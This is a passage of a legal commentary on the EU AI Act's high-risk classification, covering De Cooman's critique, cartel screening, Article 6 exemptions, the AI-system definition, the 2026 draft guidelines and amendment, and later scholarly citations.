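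By De Cooman's count, any breach of competition law was a crime in Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Ireland and Slovenia. Another ten countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain, criminalised specific breaches such as bid-rigging, in which firms secretly agree who will win a contract. France, Romania, Czechia and Slovakia did so only in special circumstances such as fraud, and Cyprus punished only obstruction of the authority. The other seven, including the Netherlands and Sweden, had no such crimes. Bid-rigging is especially relevant because public tenders produce the open data that machine learning needs. The same tool for screening tenders could therefore have been high-risk in Germany and unregulated in the Netherlands, even though the AI Act was meant to harmonise the rules.

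De Cooman considers a broad reading of "criminal offences" in the proposal that would have covered screening everywhere. The European Court of Human Rights looks beyond national labels to the nature of an offence and the severity of the penalty, and on that basis it has treated competition fines in France and Italy as criminal. He rejects this reading because the same court separates a "hard core" of criminal law from a periphery that includes tax and customs penalties. Recital 38 kept administrative tax and customs proceedings out of the high-risk class, so he reasons that competition proceedings, which are also peripheral, should be out as well. He admits in a footnote that the recital could support the opposite conclusion, since the Commission could have named competition law next to tax and customs if it had wanted to exclude it. He asked legislators to settle the matter, with an express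 exclusion if that was what they meant.

The conclusion about countries like Germany is doubtful for another reason. De Cooman relies on point 6(e) of Annex III, which covers predicting offences by profiling natural persons or by assessing the traits or past crimes of "natural persons or groups". He notes that the point is restricted to natural persons (humans, not companies), but then treats cartel screens as covered wherever cartels are crimes. A screen that compares companies' bids does not obviously assess a human being.

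### The Act and the 2026 draft guidelines

The final text of the Act does not include the clarification De Cooman asked for. Article 3(46) still defines law enforcement by criminal offences and penalties. Recital 59 repeats the exception for tax and customs authorities and extends it to financial intelligence units, which analyse reports of suspected money laundering, but it does not mention competition authorities. Both readings in his footnote are still possible.

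The Act does give competition authorities information about other organisations' AI. *Article 74* of the Act, as amended up to July 2026, requires the bodies that supervise AI systems to report to competition authorities every year on anything they find that may matter for competition law. This requirement puts no duties on the authorities' own AI.

The draft guidelines of May 2026 come closest to an answer, although they are not binding. The European Commission considers that a tool intended only to assess companies falls outside any listed use that refers to natural persons. The examples in the Commission's *Law Enforcement* do not mention cartels, but some are similar. A system that looks for suspicious patterns in financial transactions is not high-risk unless it adds personal data and assesses individuals. Customs software that searches shipping data for anomalies is not high-risk either.

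On this reading, a screen that uses only company data is not high-risk in either Germany or the Netherlands. That would change if the tool scored individual managers for their likely part in a criminal cartel, or if investigators used AI to judge whether an incriminating email was genuine. The uneven treatment that worried De Cooman largely disappears, but only because high-risk duties don't apply to ordinary screening anywhere.

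Cartel screening supports De Cooman's general argument less well than recommender systems do. It shows that a tool outside the high-risk list can have the same faults as one on it, and that the requirements for high-risk systems would have been useful, but not that the danger is equal. Recital 59 justifies the strict rules for law enforcement by the risk of surveillance, arrest and loss of liberty, and a company can't be arrested. A flag only starts an inquiry, and the authority still has to prove its case with evidence that the company can contest in court. The example is strongest in countries where managers can go to prison for rigging bids. There, a false alarm can put a person under criminal investigation, but under the draft guidelines the screen would still not be high-risk if it had looked only at company data.

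## What the 2024 Act and later measures changed, and how scholars used the article

The Act fills one gap that De Cooman had found in the proposal. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm. This idea is familiar in engineering, and EU product law already had a similar definition.

The definition of risk suits a lift door better than a system that screens job applications. Suppose one system wrongly rejects one applicant in ten, and another wrongly has one traveller in 100,000 detained. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, the two are equally risky when a detention is 10,000 times as bad as a rejection, but there is no scale for comparing those harms. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that different ways of combining probability and severity give different results, and that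 the Commission has not presented a method. They think the Act implies a "severity-first" approach.

A system still qualifies as high-risk only through product safety law or Annex III, not through the definition itself. The definition matters when the Commission considers adding a use to Annex III.

Annex III still has eight areas but now lists 25 uses instead of 21. The additions include emotion recognition, pricing life and health insurance, and software that monitors exams for cheating. Small lenders lost their exemption for credit scoring. A few uses were removed, such as checking travel documents. The additions support De Cooman's argument, because exam-monitoring software was as dangerous in 2021 as in 2024 and was in the proposal's residual category only because the Commission had not listed it.

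Under Article 7, the Commission can now remove high-risk uses as well as add them, but additions must still fall within the eight areas. Cabral, in *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act*, notes that the Commission must report by August 2028, and then every four years, on whether the Act needs new areas. Creating one would take new legislation, so the Commission still cannot add the companion chatbot for lonely teenagers on its own.

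### A way out of the class but no way in

In the proposal, every system with a listed use was high-risk. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider take its system out of the class if the system poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of something a human has already done
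- it detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing the human assessment
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

A university might buy one tool that converts foreign transcripts into a common format and another that ranks applicants. The first is probably exempt because it performs a narrow procedural task. The second is not, according to the summary of the Commission's draft guidelines in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026). A system that profiles people can never be exempt. Providers assess for themselves whether a system is exempt, but they must document the assessment before release and register the system in an EU database.

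This partly addresses De Cooman's worry about regulating too much, but does nothing about regulating too little. Providers can use the individual assessment to show that a listed system is safer than its listing implies, but nobody can use it to have a dangerous unlisted system classed as high-risk. In *Rebuilding the pyramid*, a 2025 article on the Act's risk classes, Gasiola calls this "a significant loophole" that the Act should have addressed.

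Under Article 79, a national authority can investigate any AI system that it has good reason to think presents a risk. The authority then checks whether the system complies with the Act, but the Act imposes very few requirements on systems not listed as high-risk. Other laws, such as those on product safety and data protection, may give the authority more grounds to act.

### Duties outside the high-risk class

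Article 95 of the Act keeps the voluntary codes of conduct that De Cooman doubted. The 2026 amendment changed only one paragraph of Article 95, so that the codes take account of somewhat larger firms as well as small ones.

The Act added one binding duty that applies even to unlisted systems. Article 4 originally required organisations that provide or use AI to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Since 2026 they have only had to take measures that support its development, without guaranteeing any particular level. This may prevent some careless use, but it doesn't require anyone to test the system.

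The Act's scope also depends partly on the risk class, because Article 2 excludes free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules. The Act may therefore not apply at all to an open-source system that is not listed as high-risk. Article 2 also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems developed solely for scientific research.

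The largest addition concerns general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks, like the language models behind chatbots. Their providers have duties on documentation and copyright, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes such risks when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risks, a power it lacks over AI systems in general.

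These duties apply to the maker of the model. A firm that builds a companion chatbot on someone else's model doesn't take them on just by using the model, but it must tell users they are talking to a machine and comply with the bans in Article 5.

### What counts as AI

De Cooman did not discuss the definition of an "AI system". That definition has since raised a separate problem of scope, because software that does not meet it falls outside the Act, however dangerous it is.

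The Act dropped the proposal's list of techniques. Under Article 3(1), an AI system is machine-based, operates with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. "Machine-based" replaces "software", which resolves Italy's concern about AI built into chips. The ability to infer distinguishes AI systems from ordinary programs that only follow rules written by people.

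In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on this definition. They exclude some systems that can infer only in a narrow way, including basic data processing and very simple forecasts, such as predicting a price from its past average. They also exclude systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, and mention linear and logistic regression in this category, which are statistical methods for predicting an outcome from several inputs. On a broad reading of these exclusions, the ice cream forecaster would no longer count as AI, as it did under the 2021 proposal.

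The same reading could exclude tools with much more serious effects. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid roughly matched the accuracy of COMPAS, the program in the *Loomis* case, with a regression that used only a person's age and number of previous convictions. If regression is not AI, a supplier could sell such a tool to the police without any duties under the Act, even though predicting reoffending is on the high-risk list.

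A narrower reading is more convincing. The passage concerns regression as an aid to optimisation, whereas a regression fitted to the records of past offenders learns from them how to make predictions about new people. It would also be odd if a supplier could escape the Act by choosing a simpler method that did the same harm. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

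### A list or a test

The main argument for a list is legal certainty, but the evidence is discouraging. In 2023 the appliedAI Initiative, a Munich organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business under the rules then being negotiated. It found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and could not classify the other 40%. The high-risk share was therefore between 18% and 58%, whereas the Commission had expected 5% to 15%.

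The sample was not a random selection of all AI systems, and the final text may have settled some of the doubtful cases. Gasiola cites the study, together with De Cooman, to support the presumption that most systems belong in the residual category. The figures are compatible with that presumption but don't establish it, since fewer than half of the systems were clearly not high-risk.

In *The Brussels Sphinx's Riddle*, Bertolini, Fedorczyk and colleagues (2025) rewrite Article 6 as a riddle of more than eighty words that asks what a high-risk system is. They warn that a provider who treats every doubtful system as high-risk will face heavy costs and may fall behind competitors. Their case studies include security robots and drone docking stations, where it is hard to say what counts as a "safety component" or when outside assessment is "required". Like De Cooman, they object that Annex III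 does not rest on an objective assessment of risk.

Much of this uncertainty comes from the references to product law and the exemptions in Article 6(3), which add a case-by-case judgement to the list, rather than from the use of a list itself. Providers of listed systems therefore face some of the unpredictability of a general test, but people affected by unlisted systems do not get the protection that such a test would offer.

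Cabral proposes a general test instead, in which every provider would assess its system's risk to fundamental rights, perhaps by adapting the impact assessment that the Act already requires of some organisations. Systems in Annex III would be presumed high-risk unless they met the conditions for exemption, and product law would remain another route to high-risk status.

He argues that this would also help companies. A firm with a long development cycle could apply the test early and roughly predict how the law would treat the finished product. Under a list, it might design an unlisted product before legislators added new rules, as happened with general-purpose models. Providers of borderline systems would also have a reason to make them safer, because lower risk would mean fewer duties.

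One objection is that providers would be judging themselves. Cabral replies that the presumption would maintain the current protection for listed uses, and that enforcement would limit abuse. But the presumption doesn't help with unlisted uses, which were De Cooman's concern. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which providers choose methods or adjust measurable features to get a lower classification. An authority would find it hard to prove these providers wrong, because there is no agreed way to measure harm to fundamental rights.

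A self-assessment would still give the authority a document to challenge, which providers of unlisted systems do not currently have to supply. The test would probably cover more of the dangerous systems than the list does, but it would be less predictable than Cabral suggests until the Commission or the courts had explained how to apply it. Cabral opposes changing the Act immediately because companies are already preparing to comply with it. He would introduce the test when legislators next have to reopen the list, possibly after the 2028 review.

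### The draft guidelines of May 2026

The Commission has tried to reduce the uncertainty with guidelines on classification. These were due by 2 February 2026, but it did not publish a draft until 19 May. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the consultation was extended to 23 July, and the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. It does not appear to have published one by early December.

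The draft gives many examples of systems that are or are not high-risk, and takes a strict approach to products with many uses. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. A general office assistant that could also screen job applicants might then be high-risk. Forbidding recruitment in the terms of service would not prevent this if the advertising showed the assistant sorting CVs.

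This makes it harder to avoid the high-risk class through vague descriptions. But the assistant is high-risk only because one of its possible uses is on the list. A product with a single, clearly described use that is not on the list stays outside the class, whatever harm it does.

### The 2026 amendment

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties for Annex III uses will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. A model of system already on the market before the duties begin generally does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly.

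The amendment altered Article 6, mostly to narrow it. Under the amendment, software used only for purposes such as convenience, user assistance or better performance is not a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The software that predicts a lift's next call would therefore stay outside the high-risk class. A product that needs third-party assessment only because of risks such as radio interference no longer meets the second condition of Article 6(1).

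The amendment also moved machinery to the part of Annex I that includes cars and aircraft, so most of the Act no longer applies to it directly. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by August 2028. The amendment kept the exemptions in Article 6(3), with simpler registration. None of its 47 recitals mentions a change to the uses in Annex III.

The amendment did close one gap outside the high-risk class. "Nudification" apps, which make realistic nude images of real people without their consent, were not on the high-risk list. The Act's rules on deepfakes required at most a label, which does little to help the person depicted. The European Union now describes such systems as a "severe risk" and bans them, along with systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The Commission announced that the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026.

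This is the best example so far of what De Cooman warned about. Two years after adopting the Act, legislators decided that a kind of system outside the high-risk class was bad enough to prohibit. The ban also covers systems whose providers did not intend them to produce such images, if the systems can foreseeably and repeatedly do so without significant technical changes and lack reasonable safeguards.

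The example also shows that legislators can correct a gap fairly quickly. The Commission proposed the amending regulation in November 2025, and Parliament and the Council adopted it the following July. Cabral argues that the ordinary procedure may be too slow, citing a narrow change to the EU's cybersecurity law that took more than a year and a half. But in 2026 the legislators were hurrying to postpone duties due to start that August, and without such a deadline they might take much longer to correct a gap.

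### How scholars have used the article

Gustavo Gil Gasiola, a legal scholar at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, cites De Cooman in two later works, one with two co-authors.

Gasiola cites De Cooman for the description of the lowest class as a residual category, the criticism that the criteria for the upper classes are too narrow, and the problem of dangerous systems in unlisted areas. Gasiola also cites other authors for each of these criticisms, some of whom had published in 2021, so the article was part of a wider debate. Gasiola cites the article by title but does not use the idea of a Humpty Dumpty fallacy.

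Gasiola also disagrees with De Cooman, who accepted the Commission's four risk classes. He argues that the transparency rules are not a risk class, because they apply to any system that meets their conditions, including high-risk ones. The supposed class also has no common set of duties, since the duties for a chatbot differ from those for a deepfake generator.

Gasiola is right about this, and it strengthens De Cooman's complaint that the law neglects the middle of the risk scale. Gasiola finds one middle category in the final Act: systems that leave the high-risk class under Article 6(3) but must still be documented and registered. The category is very small, and only systems with listed uses can fall into it. He calls it "non-high risk", which is confusing because De Cooman used almost the same term for the residual category.

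Gasiola and colleagues cite De Cooman only for the residual category. Just before the citation, they write that minimal-risk systems "do not pose significant risks" and therefore have no mandatory requirements. This fairly describes what the legislators assumed, but if read as a claim about the systems themselves, it is the inference that De Cooman called a fallacy.

These citations show that legal scholars have found the article useful, but not that it influenced the Act. The new definition of risk is not evidence of influence either, because legislators could have modelled it on existing EU product law.
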